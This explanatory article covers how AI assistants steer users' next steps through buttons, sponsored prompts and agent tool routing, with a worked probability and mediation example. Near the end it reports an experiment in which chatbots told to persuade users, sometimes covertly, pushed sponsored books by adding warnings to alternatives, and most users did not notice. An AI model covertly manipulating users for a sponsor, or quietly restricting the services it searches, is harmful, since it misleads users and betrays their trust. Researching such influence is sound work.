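# Behavioural redirection: how AI systems steer what users do next

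## What behavioural redirection is

Behavioural redirection is a way for an AI system to influence what people do by changing the step they take next, even if everything it tells them stays the same. Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to spend a weekend in Lisbon. The assistant gives an accurate, balanced answer that compares neighbourhoods, gives realistic prices and favours no hotel or travel company. Below the answer is a single button that opens one booking service with the dates already filled in. The user needs somewhere to stay and presses the button because it is right there.

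Nothing in the answer pushed the user towards that service. Without the button they might have opened a comparison site, gone to a hotel's own page, asked a further question, or closed the window and thought about it for a day. The button made one continuation much likelier than the others, and with it a booking through one company. An AI system redirects behaviour, then, when it changes an outcome by changing which next step a user takes, or which next step an agent takes for the user. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and chooses its own tools.)

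A change is measured against what the system and the user would have done without the button, which is usually called the baseline. A traveller who books every trip through that service would have ended up there anyway, so the button saved them some typing but didn't redirect them. The "next step" can be a new question, an opened page, an installed app, a service that an agent contacts out of the user's sight, or leaving the conversation.

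The Lisbon button is invented, but similar features exist. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) describes how ChatGPT can bring up an outside company's app when it seems relevant to the conversation. For example, someone talking about buying a home may see a suggestion to open Zillow, a property listings service. Booking.com and Expedia were among the seven launch partners. Advertising followed in February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises "answer independence", meaning that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The company also labels ads and separates them from the text. One of its illustrations shows tips for a potluck dinner, with an ad for a grocery company's enchilada kit underneath. If the promise holds, the tips are the same as they would have been without the ad, but the user may still click on the ad next.

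### The origin of the term

The term comes from Qiu and Mei (2026), two University of Michigan researchers, in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. They argue that companies and researchers concentrate on the visible ad, the named product in a marked slot, while generative AI lets commercial interests act at less visible points. They define commercial influence causally, as the difference between what happens with an intervention and what would have happened without it. They sort this influence into four tiers by what the intervention acts on.

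The first tier is the product mention, where a brand appears in the response, either as a labelled placement or worked into a recommendation. The second, content framing, promotes a category or a storyline. For example, a dominant treadmill maker pays for the general advice that everyone should own a good treadmill. Behavioural redirection is the third tier, and it promotes an action or a path, such as a link, a follow-up query or the use of a certain tool. The fourth, long-term preference shaping, favours certain brands or trade-offs across many conversations until the user's own preferences change.

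The tiers are ordered roughly from easy to hard to detect, and a single response can combine several. For example, it can name a product, describe its category favourably and propose a next action, and only the product name would be easy to spot. Qiu and Mei write the third tier as a sum of probabilities over the situations the user might be in next.

They acknowledge that much of the evidence above the scheme's first tier only demonstrates that something is feasible, and that the hidden routing inside agents does not fit cleanly into any one tier. They also cover only advertising, but behavioural redirection is broader. An assistant that suggests one more question because its makers want longer conversations is also redirecting the user, even though it isn't selling anything.

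### Where an assistant can affect the next step

An ordinary chat product has quite a few places where this can happen:

- Suggested questions are ready-written queries that the user can click instead of typing their own.
- A closing offer is a sentence at the end of an answer proposing what the assistant could do or tell next, for instance to turn the Lisbon tips into a day-by-day plan.
- Links decide which pages are one click away, and whether the user has an easy way out of the conversation at all.
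- App suggestions put another company's service inside the chat, usually with a button to connect it.
- Tool calls are requests that the assistant itself sends to an outside service. Qiu and Mei's example is an agent that searches Expedia and not Booking.com, or the reverse, while the user sees only the results.
- Defaults are the settings that apply if the user does nothing, such as a pre-selected filter or payment method.
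- Added effort works in the other direction: an option stays available but takes more clicks, more typing or more patience to reach.

Perplexity, an AI search engine, began testing sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024. According to Search Engine Land's *Perplexity begins testing ads as sponsored follow-up questions*, the questions were labelled "sponsored" and Perplexity's own system wrote the answers. This is close to a pure case of redirection, because advertisers paid for the question but did not influence the answer. TechCentral.ie's *Perplexity temporarily halts ads over trust concerns* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company began phasing out advertising at the end of 2025 because it was worried about users' trust.

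Qiu and Mei cite Perplexity's format as "one of the few deployed examples to date", but a larger one existed when they wrote in May 2026. Amazon Ads' *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026) announced that clickable questions about advertised products, in beta since November 2025, would become generally available in the United States on 25 March 2026, with advertisers paying per click. Amazon enrols existing campaigns automatically. Clicking a question may open a conversation with Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, or show an answer on the spot. In June the company said it would extend the format to other companies' websites from July, where a banner might show a question such as "What hair types is this best for?" and tapping it would start a conversation with Amazon's assistant. Amazon Ads' *The new creative advantage* (2026) reports that nearly 20% of shoppers who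 interact with a prompt in Amazon's own shops continue the conversation.

Click volumes may still be tiny. EMARKETER's *Rufus ads open a window into Amazon’s AI* reports figures from one midsized seller, whose prompts drew 88 of the 500,000 clicks on all its Amazon ads over the same period, or about one in 5,700. This is one account early in the format's life, so it is weak evidence of how the format will develop, but it is a useful check on the impression the announcements give.

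Newer ad formats extend the user's next step into a conversation. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which a user who clicks an ad in ChatGPT can start talking to an agent that a business sponsors. Schwartz's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes this conversation as labelled and separate from the one the user was having. The original answer doesn't change, but the user is now talking to an agent whose sponsor has something to sell. Amazon goes further on its Echo Show devices. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) describes a format in which a person sees an ad for a pizza chain, talks to the assistant Alexa+ about it, and has the order placed without leaving the ad.

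How advertisers pay also matters here. ChatGPT's first ads were priced by the number of times people saw them. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* announced per-click bidding, which lets advertisers tie their spending more closely to "the actions people take after seeing an ad". OpenAI then earns money from an ad bought this way only when a user clicks it.

### Choice architecture and nudging

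People knew that the arrangement of options affects what we pick long before chatbots existed. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised terms for this in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Choice architecture is the arrangement of options, defaults and effort in which a person decides. A nudge is any feature of that arrangement that predictably shifts behaviour without removing options or changing financial incentives much, and it must be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food isn't, because it removes an option. In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) call the person who creates the environment a choice architect, whose purpose is to help people choose better "as judged by themselves".

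*Digital Nudging* (Weinmann, Schneider and vom Brocke, 2016) applied the idea to screens. It defines digital nudging as the use of interface elements to guide behaviour when people make choices on a screen. Its main examples are defaults. The payment app Square made tipping the default on its checkout screen, so customers who did not want to tip had to say so. Tips went up, most of all in places where people had rarely tipped before. The article also cites a study outside the digital world, in which switching organ donation from opt-in to opt-out nearly doubled the share of people who consented. The definition does not require a nudge to be good for anyone. The article mentions European budget airlines that present optional extras in ways meant to lead customers into buying them, and calls such nudges unethical.

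It also claims that there is no neutral way to present choices, which makes redirection harder to define. If every layout steers, then the Lisbon answer without a button steers users too, towards whichever service they happen to remember, and it becomes hard to say what leaving them alone would look like. The concept is still usable if one compares the page with the button to a stated alternative, such as no button or three buttons in random order. The size of the redirection, and sometimes its direction, depends on which alternative one picks, so a claim that an assistant redirects its users is incomplete without a stated alternative.

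Qiu and Mei base their third tier on research on nudging. The assistant makes some next steps more noticeable or easier, offers some as defaults and puts friction in front of others. The concept of a nudge fits buttons and suggested questions well, but it fits agents less well, because a nudge must be easy to avoid and users can't easily avoid a restriction they never learn about, such as an agent searching only one travel service. Qiu and Mei call this "total foreclosure". A search engine that demotes a competitor still lists it lower down the page, whereas an agent that calls one service leaves the others out entirely. Behavioural redirection therefore includes nudging but also covers cases outside Thaler and Sunstein's definition.

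### Who does the steering

The button under the Lisbon answer could have got there in several ways. The booking service may have paid for it, which is advertising. The company that runs the assistant may own the booking service and favour it without outside payment, which is called self-preferencing. Or a third party may have tampered with what the model reads, without the platform's cooperation, for example by wording a web page or product description so that the model picks it. Qiu and Mei distinguish these three sources of commercial steering because they need different remedies. Paid advertising calls for disclosure, self-preferencing for antitrust enforcement, and tampering for platform security. The three buttons could look identical to the user. Turning down advertising removes only the paid kind. Anthropic, for instance, has said that its assistant Claude will stay free of ads, but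 Qiu and Mei point out that outsiders can still influence such a system through the material it retrieves.

An interface can steer users' choices by accident, as Weinmann and colleagues stress. Schneider, Weinmann and vom Brocke (2018) write in *Digital Nudging* that software engineers become choice architects "knowingly or unknowingly". For example, one link has to come first, and it may get more clicks whether or not anyone wanted that.

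An episode from late 2025 is hard to classify as either intentional or accidental. ChatGPT users, including a subscriber to the $200-a-month Pro plan, found a prompt to connect the fitness company Peloton's app under conversations unrelated to exercise, one of them about Elon Musk. They took it for an ad. TechSpot reported that an OpenAI employee denied this, saying there was "no financial component", but conceded that the irrelevant suggestion made for a bad experience. OpenAI then switched off this kind of suggestion, and TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* quotes the company as admitting "we fell short". One could argue that this was mild self-preferencing, since OpenAI owns the app platform, though not Peloton. OpenAI certainly meant ChatGPT to suggest apps, but apparently not to suggest Peloton in those conversations.

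Unintended steering could also build up slowly. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), published the same December, mentions experiments in which the choice of app to show depends on the conversation, usage patterns and the user's preferences, and says ChatGPT may in future recommend apps that prove popular. This is conjecture, but if people use an app because ChatGPT recommends it, and ChatGPT recommends it because people use it, an early lead could grow into a large share of the traffic without anyone having chosen to favour that app.

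### Redirection that helps

Redirection is not bad in itself. The Lisbon user who got a room in two clicks may be entirely satisfied, and might otherwise have spent an hour on comparison sites and ended up in the same hotel. Qiu and Mei say that commercial influence is not always harmful, because people have limited attention and too much information, and a system that brings up a relevant product can help them act on preferences they already hold. Amazon similarly defends its prompts by saying that shoppers often have questions the product page does not answer, though it also earns money from the clicks. Redirection is even easier to accept outside commerce. For example, hardly anyone would object to an assistant that answers a question about chest pain and puts a button to call an ambulance underneath.

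The term names a mechanism, and whether a given use of it is welcome depends on whose interest the step serves, whether the user could easily have done something else, and whether they would endorse the result. These facts can be hard to determine. Qiu and Mei give the example of an assistant that advises a shopper to check reviews before buying. This is sensible advice that most people would give a friend, but the same words could also be a promotion for a particular review site.

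## The probability formula, step by step

The Lisbon button raises the chance of a booking without changing a word of the answer. Qiu and Mei express that idea in a short formula with four symbols:

- x is the outcome that someone wants to promote. Qiu and Mei define it as a commercial object, such as a product, and look at the chance that it is "recommended or selected". Those are different events, since an assistant could recommend a booking service to everybody and hardly anybody might use it. In the Lisbon example, x is a completed booking through the service with the button.
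- u is the user, or more exactly the user's preferences.
- c is the context the user is in now, meaning the conversation, the question or the situation.
- c′ (read "c prime") is the next context, meaning the situation the user is in after the next step.

A vertical bar means "given", so P(x|u,c) is the probability of x given this user in this context. The formula is:

P(x|u,c) = Σ P(x|u,c′) P(c′|u,c)

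The Σ stands for a sum over every possible next context. For each one, multiply the chance that the user goes there, P(c′|u,c), by the chance of the outcome once they are there, P(x|u,c′). Adding up the results gives the overall chance of the outcome. P(c′|u,c) is the transition probability, and behavioural redirection means changing it. (Qiu and Mei write content framing as a similar sum, over product categories or storylines.)

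### The Lisbon numbers

Suppose the user does one of three things after reading the answer. The numbers are invented.

| Next context | Chance of booking once there | Chance of going there without the button | Chance of going there with the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the booking service | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Asks about neighbourhoods | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Leaves | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Without the button, the chance of a booking is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.088. With it, the chance is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.142. Out of a thousand such users, 142 book instead of 88. The button doesn't change the chance of booking within any context, but it doubles the number of users who open the service.

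The transition probabilities must add up to 1, so the button can only gain users whom the other two contexts lose. This works only if the contexts cover every possibility and never overlap. Browser tabs can violate the second condition, because a user can open the booking service in a new tab and carry on chatting. The analyst can either count only the user's first step or add a fourth context for people who do both. Paranjape, West and colleagues (2015) faced the same problem in *Improving Website Hyperlink Structure Using Server Logs* when they modelled how people move around Wikipedia. In one of their models, a reader follows exactly one link from each page. In another, the reader decides about each link separately, so the click rates need not add up to 1. Qiu and Mei's sum requires the first kind of model. Paranjape and colleagues also treat stopping as a click on a special page that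 every other page links to, which is equivalent to listing "leaves" among the contexts.

A new button may not change what users do. Of the 800,000 links that editors added to the English Wikipedia in February 2015, 66% got no clicks in March. If nobody presses the Lisbon button, the transition probabilities stay at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so there is no redirection.

### The effect measure and the meaning of "do"

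To measure commercial influence of any kind, Qiu and Mei subtract one probability from another:

P(x|do(π),u,c) − P(x|do(∅),u,c)

Here π is the intervention, such as showing the button, and ∅ means no intervention. In the example, the difference is 0.142 − 0.088 = 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points.

The word "do" means that somebody sets a condition from outside rather than just observing it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised the notation, and in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014) he explains it with an educational programme. If researchers assign students to the programme at random, they can attribute a later difference in homework to the programme. If students sign up themselves, keen students are more likely to join, and they would have done more homework anyway.

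The same mistake is easy to make with buttons. Among the Lisbon users who see the button, 30% of those who open the service book, against fewer than 4% of the rest. This 26-point gap is nearly five times the button's effect. The gap is between people who chose to open a booking site and people who chose not to, while the button's effect is the difference between the same kind of user with and without the button.

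The measure applies to a particular user in a particular context, and an average over many users can hide large differences between them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports a simulated shopping test in which a language model chose products for artificial shoppers after an assistant had asked them a question. The model picked the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases after a neutral question and in 70% after a question targeted to favour that product, an effect of 30 points. In 16 of the cases, the sponsored product was the best choice for the shopper, and the model picked it every time with either question. All 12 extra picks therefore came from the other 24 cases, where the effect was 50 points and entirely to the shopper's disadvantage. A softer version of the intervention changed no choices. No human shoppers took part, so these figures are more useful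 for illustrating the arithmetic than for predicting behaviour.

The effect measure includes the intervention's effects by every route. It would be 0.054 whether the button had moved users to the booking service or a rewritten answer had led them to book. The sum over next contexts is needed to tell these cases apart.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula is nearly a piece of textbook probability. The law of total probability applies whenever exactly one of several events must happen. The chance of an outcome is then the chance that it happens together with the first event, plus the chance that it happens together with the second, and so on. For the next contexts this gives:

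P(x|u,c) = Σ P(x,c′|u,c)

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of one times the chance of the other given the first. Each term therefore splits in two:

P(x|u,c) = Σ P(x|u,c′,c) P(c′|u,c)

This identity is always true. Qiu and Mei's version differs only in dropping the earlier context c from one term, so that P(x|u,c′,c) becomes P(x|u,c′), though they keep c in the formula for framing. The natural reading is that c′ is an updated context that includes whatever mattered in c. The formula then assumes that once we know where the user is, how they got there makes no difference to the probability of x. Mathematicians call this the Markov property.

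This assumption is convenient because it lets an analyst take the 0.30 from the booking service's own statistics, without asking which conversation each visitor came from. But it can easily be false. Two people looking at the same booking page for the same dates have different chances of booking if one has just read that Lisbon hotels sell out in June and the other has mentioned that a cousin might put them up.

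How users reach the new context can matter too. Without the button, only people who took the trouble to find the service open it, while the button also brings in people who are merely curious. Suppose the extra 20% of users book only half as often as the original 20%, at 0.15. The average booking chance inside the service is then 0.225 instead of 0.30, the overall chance is 0.112, and the effect shrinks from 0.054 to 0.024. The success rate inside the service has fallen because different people are now in it, even though the button has made nobody less likely to book. In principle u should account for this, since it stands for the user's preferences, but in practice nobody knows those preferences well enough.

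In *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models*, Singer, Helic and colleagues (2014) tested the assumption by checking whether knowing a person's earlier pages helps to predict the next one. They used three sets of web data, two from games in which players navigate Wikipedia towards a target page and one from free browsing on the news site MSNBC. They found that a model without memory was good enough for practical purposes at the level of single pages, but not at the level of topics, where models with a memory of two or three steps fitted best.

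The page-level result is weaker support for the formula than it seems. There are so many possible sequences of pages that the data were too sparse to justify a model with memory, even if people's choices did depend on their history. The topic-level result is probably a better guide to a chat, where the contexts are more like "asks about neighbourhoods" than particular pages. That is a guess, since people may well behave differently in a conversation than on a website.

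A standard fix is to include the history in the context. Singer and colleagues note that a model with memory becomes a model without it if each state is a sequence of recent steps. For a chat assistant, c′ could be the entire transcript plus the latest click. The assumption then holds almost by definition, but hardly any two users share a context, so one can't estimate how often people in that context book. Broader contexts make the sum usable but the assumption doubtful.

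### How large the effect can be

If the booking chance within each context stays fixed, the effect of redirection is limited to the share of users moved times the difference between the average booking chance where they end up and the average where they would have been. In the example, the button moves 0.2 of the users to the booking service, where the booking chance is 0.30. Half of them would otherwise have asked about neighbourhoods, at 0.05, and half would have left, at 0.01, for an average of 0.03. The effect is 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.03) = 0.054, as before.

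Nobody can end up anywhere better than the best context or come from anywhere worse than the worst. The effect therefore can't exceed the share of users moved times the gap between the best and the worst context:

0.2 × (0.30 − 0.01) = 0.2 × 0.29 = 0.058

The button comes close to this limit. It would reach it if every user it moved would otherwise have left.

"Share of users moved" here means the net change, which is the sum of the increases in the transition probabilities, ignoring the decreases. If the button also annoyed a few people who would have opened the service and drew in as many others to replace them, the bound would stay the same.

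The bound is useful because it requires only the maximum shift in users and the maximum gap between contexts. If a suggested link shifts at most 1% of users, and the contexts differ by at most 29 percentage points, then redirection can add no more than about three bookings per thousand users. A large effect requires both a large shift and a large gap. An agent that sends every request to one service can shift all of its users, so only the gap limits its effect.

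### Splitting a mixed change

Real changes to a product usually change the booking chances too. The Lisbon button, for example, opens the service with the dates already filled in, which could make booking easier for anyone who gets there. Suppose it raises the booking chance inside the service from 0.30 to 0.40. The overall chance with the new page is then 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.182, which is 0.094 above the original 0.088.

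To find how much of the 0.094 is redirection, it helps to apply the formula to two hypothetical pages. The first has the button but no filled-in dates. The second has no button, but the dates appear for anyone who finds the service on their own.

| | Dates not filled in | Dates filled in |
|---|---|---|
| No button | 0.088 | 0.108 |
| Button | 0.142 | 0.182 |

If we add the button first, the chance rises from 0.088 to 0.142, so redirection is 0.054 and the dates add the remaining 0.040. If we add the dates first, the chance rises to 0.108 and the button then raises it to 0.182, so redirection is 0.074 and the dates add 0.020. Both calculations are correct, and both give a total increase of 0.094.

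The order of calculation determines which of the two changes is credited with 0.020 of the effect. This amount comes from the extra 20% of users who open the service because of the button and whose chance of booking is 10 percentage points higher because of the dates (0.2 × 0.10 = 0.020). Statisticians call this part an interaction because it occurs only when both changes are made.

The two redirection figures suit different purposes. Adding the button to the original page gains 0.054, while removing it from the finished page but keeping the dates loses 0.074. A company that wants to know how much a plain button would add needs the lower figure, and a regulator considering a ban on the button needs the higher one. If the purpose isn't clear, it seems best to report both.

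The split also depends on how the analyst defines the contexts, which may be the more serious problem. Suppose an analyst treats "opens the service with an empty form" and "opens the service with the dates filled in" as two separate contexts, with booking chances of 0.30 and 0.40. The new page then moves everyone who opens the service from the first context to the second. The booking chance within each context hasn't changed, so the entire 0.094 counts as redirection, even though the page and the users are the same as before. A redirection figure therefore means little without the list of contexts used to calculate it.

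### The link to causal mediation analysis

Statisticians study this problem in causal mediation analysis, which examines how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, gave general definitions that do not require effects to add up. In his terms, the new page is the treatment, the next context is the mediator and the booking is the outcome. The "natural indirect effect" is the change in the outcome if the mediator behaved as it does under the treatment while everything else stayed as it was without the treatment. For the simplest case, Pearl's formula keeps the old outcome rates and changes only the probabilities of the mediator's values, which gives 0.054 with the Lisbon numbers. The "natural direct effect" uses the new rates and the old probabilities, and gives 0.020.

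The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.074, not the total effect of 0.094, because neither includes the interaction. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from treatment to no treatment. For the finished Lisbon page, the reverse change means removing the filled-in dates while users still follow the new paths. Its direct effect is −0.040, so the total is 0.054 − (−0.040) = 0.094. Adding the direct and indirect effects gives the correct total in linear models, where making a change and reversing it have equal and opposite effects.

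Later work calls 0.054 the "pure" indirect effect, which leaves out the interaction, and 0.074 the "total" indirect effect, which includes it (*Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects*, 2024). *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a scheme by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele that reports the interaction separately, calculating this "mediated interaction" from all four cells of the table above: 0.182 − 0.142 − 0.108 + 0.088 = 0.020.

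*Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) recommends choosing the order by starting with the effect one already takes for granted. If the filled-in dates clearly matter and the question is whether the page also redirects users, the dates come first and redirection is 0.074. If the page clearly redirects users and the question is whether the dates matter, redirection comes first and is 0.054. This advice is sensible, but it lets a company that wants a smaller figure choose the question that produces one.

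The parts can have opposite signs, and the total is then a poor guide to either of them. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2021) uses Pearl's formulas to compare early figures from China and Italy. In early March 2020, a smaller share of confirmed cases had died in Italy than in China in every age group, but Italy's overall share was about 2 percentage points higher because its confirmed cases were much older. Giving China Italy's age mix, with nothing else changed, would have raised its overall rate by more than 3 points. Age groups correspond to next contexts here. By the same arithmetic, the Lisbon page could become a tenth less persuasive in all three contexts and still produce more bookings than before (0.128 against 0.088), because many more users reach the booking service.

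A change can also do the opposite and move people away from a context that was working well. Yin and Hong (2019), in *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests*, describe experiments at the online marketplace Etsy. New versions of some recommendation panels got more clicks, but clicks on ordinary search results fell and purchases across the site showed no statistically significant change. They suggest that the panels may have helped sales directly but drawn shoppers away from search, where they would also have bought things. Tests of paid listings likewise showed more clicks on the ads and fewer on ordinary results. Someone looking only at total purchases would miss these shifts.

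### Several steps

A conversation usually has more than one next step. The formula extends by applying it again to each next context. For two steps, with c₁ as the next context and c₂ as the one after it:

P(x|u,c) = Σ Σ P(x|u,c₂) P(c₂|u,c₁) P(c₁|u,c)

The chance of a path is the product of the chances of its steps, and the double sum adds these up over every path. Paranjape and colleagues apply the same principle to estimate how many readers get from one page to another indirectly, using only the click rates between pairs of pages. The Markov assumption now has to hold at every step, so errors can build up along the path.

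The 0.05 for users who ask about neighbourhoods already includes such later steps. Suppose that after the second answer, 8% of them open the booking service, 42% ask another similar question and 50% leave. With the earlier booking chances, that gives 0.08 × 0.30 + 0.42 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.05.

If a second button, placed under the second answer, changes those shares to 28%, 32% and 40%, the booking chance after a question about neighbourhoods rises from 0.05 to 0.104. With both buttons and no filled-in dates, the overall chance is about 0.164, compared with 0.142 for the first button alone.

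The whole increase in the booking chance inside the context "asks about neighbourhoods" is redirection that happens one step later. An analyst who looks only one step ahead would wrongly put it in the remainder. A suggested question can work in the same way, if its value to the advertiser lies in the button under the next answer. The size of the redirection therefore depends on how many steps the analyst follows, as well as on which contexts they choose.

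### What the formula cannot establish

The formula holds for any probabilities that satisfy its assumption, whatever produced them. If the holiday season began in the week the button appeared, the share of users who open the booking service might double for that reason alone, and the formula would still give 0.142. The causal claim comes from the "do" in the effect measure, and it needs to be justified, usually with an experiment.

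In an experiment that randomly assigns who sees the finished page, comparing the two groups gives the total effect of 0.094 and shows how the page changed users' next steps, but not how much of the 0.094 passed through those steps. Users who are shown the button still choose whether to press it, and a traveller who is keen to book is more likely both to press it and to book. As Pearl points out, randomising the treatment does not remove hidden factors that affect both the mediator and the outcome.

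A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Pearl's formulas require four assumptions. Three of them together mean that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, both the treatment and the mediator are as good as random. The fourth concerns how a user's next step on one version of the page relates to their booking on the other version. No experiment can check this directly, because nobody sees both versions for the first time.

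A more practical route is to build the missing pages. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) propose dividing a treatment into components that one could in principle apply separately, so that later randomised trials can test claims about mediation. For the Lisbon page, the components would be the button and the filled-in dates. A company could show some users a button that leads to an empty form and measure the 0.142 directly. The 0.108 is harder to measure, because the service would have to know the dates of people who arrive without pressing anything. The approach also requires each component to act only along its own path, which could fail here because a button that mentions the dates might attract more clicks than a plain one.

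Qiu and Mei do not claim to have solved any of this, and write that their framework offers "organizing vocabulary but not formal identifiability results". The formula does show that someone would have to measure the transition probabilities with and without the intervention, and the chance of the outcome in each next context. The companies that run the assistants and the services they link to hold most of these figures.

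## How redirection differs from framing

An assistant can also win bookings by writing a different answer. It could praise the booking service's cancellation terms, skip over its fees, or spend four sentences on hotels and half a sentence on hostels. This is content framing: changing an outcome by changing which information the answer emphasises or omits, or how it words it. Qiu and Mei give framing a formula that looks much like the one for redirection:

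Framing: P(x|u,c) = Σ P(x|X,u,c) P(X|u,c)

Redirection: P(x|u,c) = Σ P(x|u,c′) P(c′|u,c)

X is a product category or a narrative, such as "home fitness equipment" or "tired people lack vitamins", and x is the promoted outcome. P(X|u,c) is the probability that X is the one that stands out for the user, and P(x|X,u,c) is the probability of x if it does. Framing changes P(X|u,c), whereas redirection changes P(c′|u,c), the probability of moving from c to c′.

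In Qiu and Mei's treadmill example, suppose that 5% of people who ask how to get fitter buy a treadmill, and that the manufacturer sponsoring the advice sells 60% of all treadmills. A treadmill belongs to only one product category, so every other term in the sum is zero, and the chance that a user buys from this manufacturer is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.030. If the advice raises the 5% to 8%, the chance becomes 0.08 × 0.60 = 0.048. The manufacturer gains 18 sales per thousand users, although the answer never names it. A rival with 5% of the market would gain only 1.5 sales from the same advice. This is why Qiu and Mei expect the buyers of framing to be market leaders and industry associations, as in the "Got Milk?" campaign.

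In the other examples, X is closer to a storyline. An answer about buying a car emphasizes the advantages of electric vehicles because that industry paid for it, or an answer about fatigue mentions vitamin deficiencies rather than lifestyle changes, which benefits supplement makers. The single-term shortcut doesn't work here, because someone who blames their tiredness on bad sleep may still buy vitamins.

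The treadmill maker could use redirection instead. It could leave the fitness advice balanced and pay for a link to its shop underneath, or pay for the assistant to search only its catalogue.

Both formulas are versions of the law of total probability, so the algebra can't distinguish framing from redirection. An analyst could write the same sales figure as a sum over categories or as a sum over next contexts. The difference is that, roughly, the categories describe what the user has in mind and the next contexts describe where the user goes.

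Researchers on choice architecture made a similar distinction before chatbots. In *Beyond Nudges*, Johnson, Shu and colleagues separate tools that structure the choice task from tools that describe the options. *Nudging to move*, a review of ways to promote exercise, explains a scheme by Münscher and colleagues in which "decision information" changes how people see the existing options, while "decision structure" changes the options themselves, for instance by pre-selecting one.

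### The same outcome by two routes

In the Lisbon example, the button raised the chance of a booking from 0.088 to 0.142. Suppose that instead of adding the button, the company rewrites the answer to praise the service's free cancellation. The same share of users open the service as before the rewrite, but they arrive more ready to book, so their chance of booking there rises from 0.30 to 0.57. The overall chance is then 0.2 × 0.57 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.142, the same as with the button.

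| Out of 1,000 users | Original page | With the button | With the rewritten answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the booking service | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Book after opening it | 60 | 120 | 114 |
| Book after asking about neighbourhoods | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| Book after leaving | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Total bookings | 88 | 142 | 142 |

The total alone doesn't show which change the company made. The number of users who open the service does, but only because this example separates framing from redirection. An answer that praises a service will normally also send more people to it, so it frames the choice and redirects users at the same time. A rise in the number who open the service therefore doesn't prove that anyone added a button.

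It therefore helps to ask separately what the company changed and how the change affected bookings. An experiment can answer both questions.

### A test for telling them apart

In one part of the test, the experimenter keeps the information the same and varies the available steps. Every user reads the same Lisbon answer, word for word, and a random half also get the button, so any difference in bookings comes from the button. In the other part, the experimenter keeps the buttons, links and their order the same, and gives a random half of the users the enthusiastic answer instead of the balanced one.

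Running all four combinations at once is better because an enthusiastic answer may make the button more tempting. Recording the next step as well as the booking shows whether the new wording worked by sending people somewhere else or by making them keener to book once they got there.

"The same answer" has to mean a stored text, because if the experimenter only repeats the prompt, the model may word each answer differently, which would make the comparison less clear. The button's label should also be as plain as possible, since "Open the booking service" adds less information than "See Lisbon's best deals".

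### Words against order in a book shop

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment close to the half of the test that varies the words. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. The software had randomly chosen a fifth of the books it showed to be sponsored, though most participants didn't know this. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time.

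The researchers randomly assigned people to five conditions. One group used an ordinary search page that showed ten results at a time, with the two sponsored books first. The other four groups talked to a chatbot powered by a randomly chosen model (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b). Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received five books, one of them sponsored, and showed them in a row that users could swipe through.

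In the placement condition, the sponsored book came first in the row and the chatbot described all five books neutrally. In the persuasion condition, the display was the same, but the researchers told the model to talk people into choosing the sponsored book. A third chat group got the same persuasion with "Sponsored" labels and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. For the last group, the researchers told the model to persuade subtly and hide that it was doing so.

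| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and participants who noticed no bias score zero. Most participants noticed no bias, and in the active persuasion condition 22.3% reported any. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

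Moving from search to chat placement added 4.4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Telling the model to persuade, with the display unchanged, added another 34.4 points. The labels and the warning subtracted 5.7 points, also not a significant difference, while concealment subtracted 20.5. The five models did not differ significantly within any condition.

The chatbots often steered readers by criticising the alternatives. Under active persuasion, they attached caveats or warnings to ordinary books more often than to sponsored ones (a gap of 55 percentage points), and wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book. Among the tactics that Salvi and colleagues coded, these warnings were the strongest predictor of a sponsored choice, followed by flat, minimal descriptions of the other books. This is a correlation, because the models picked their own tactics in each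 conversation, and readers who were easy to persuade may also have prompted more of these warnings.

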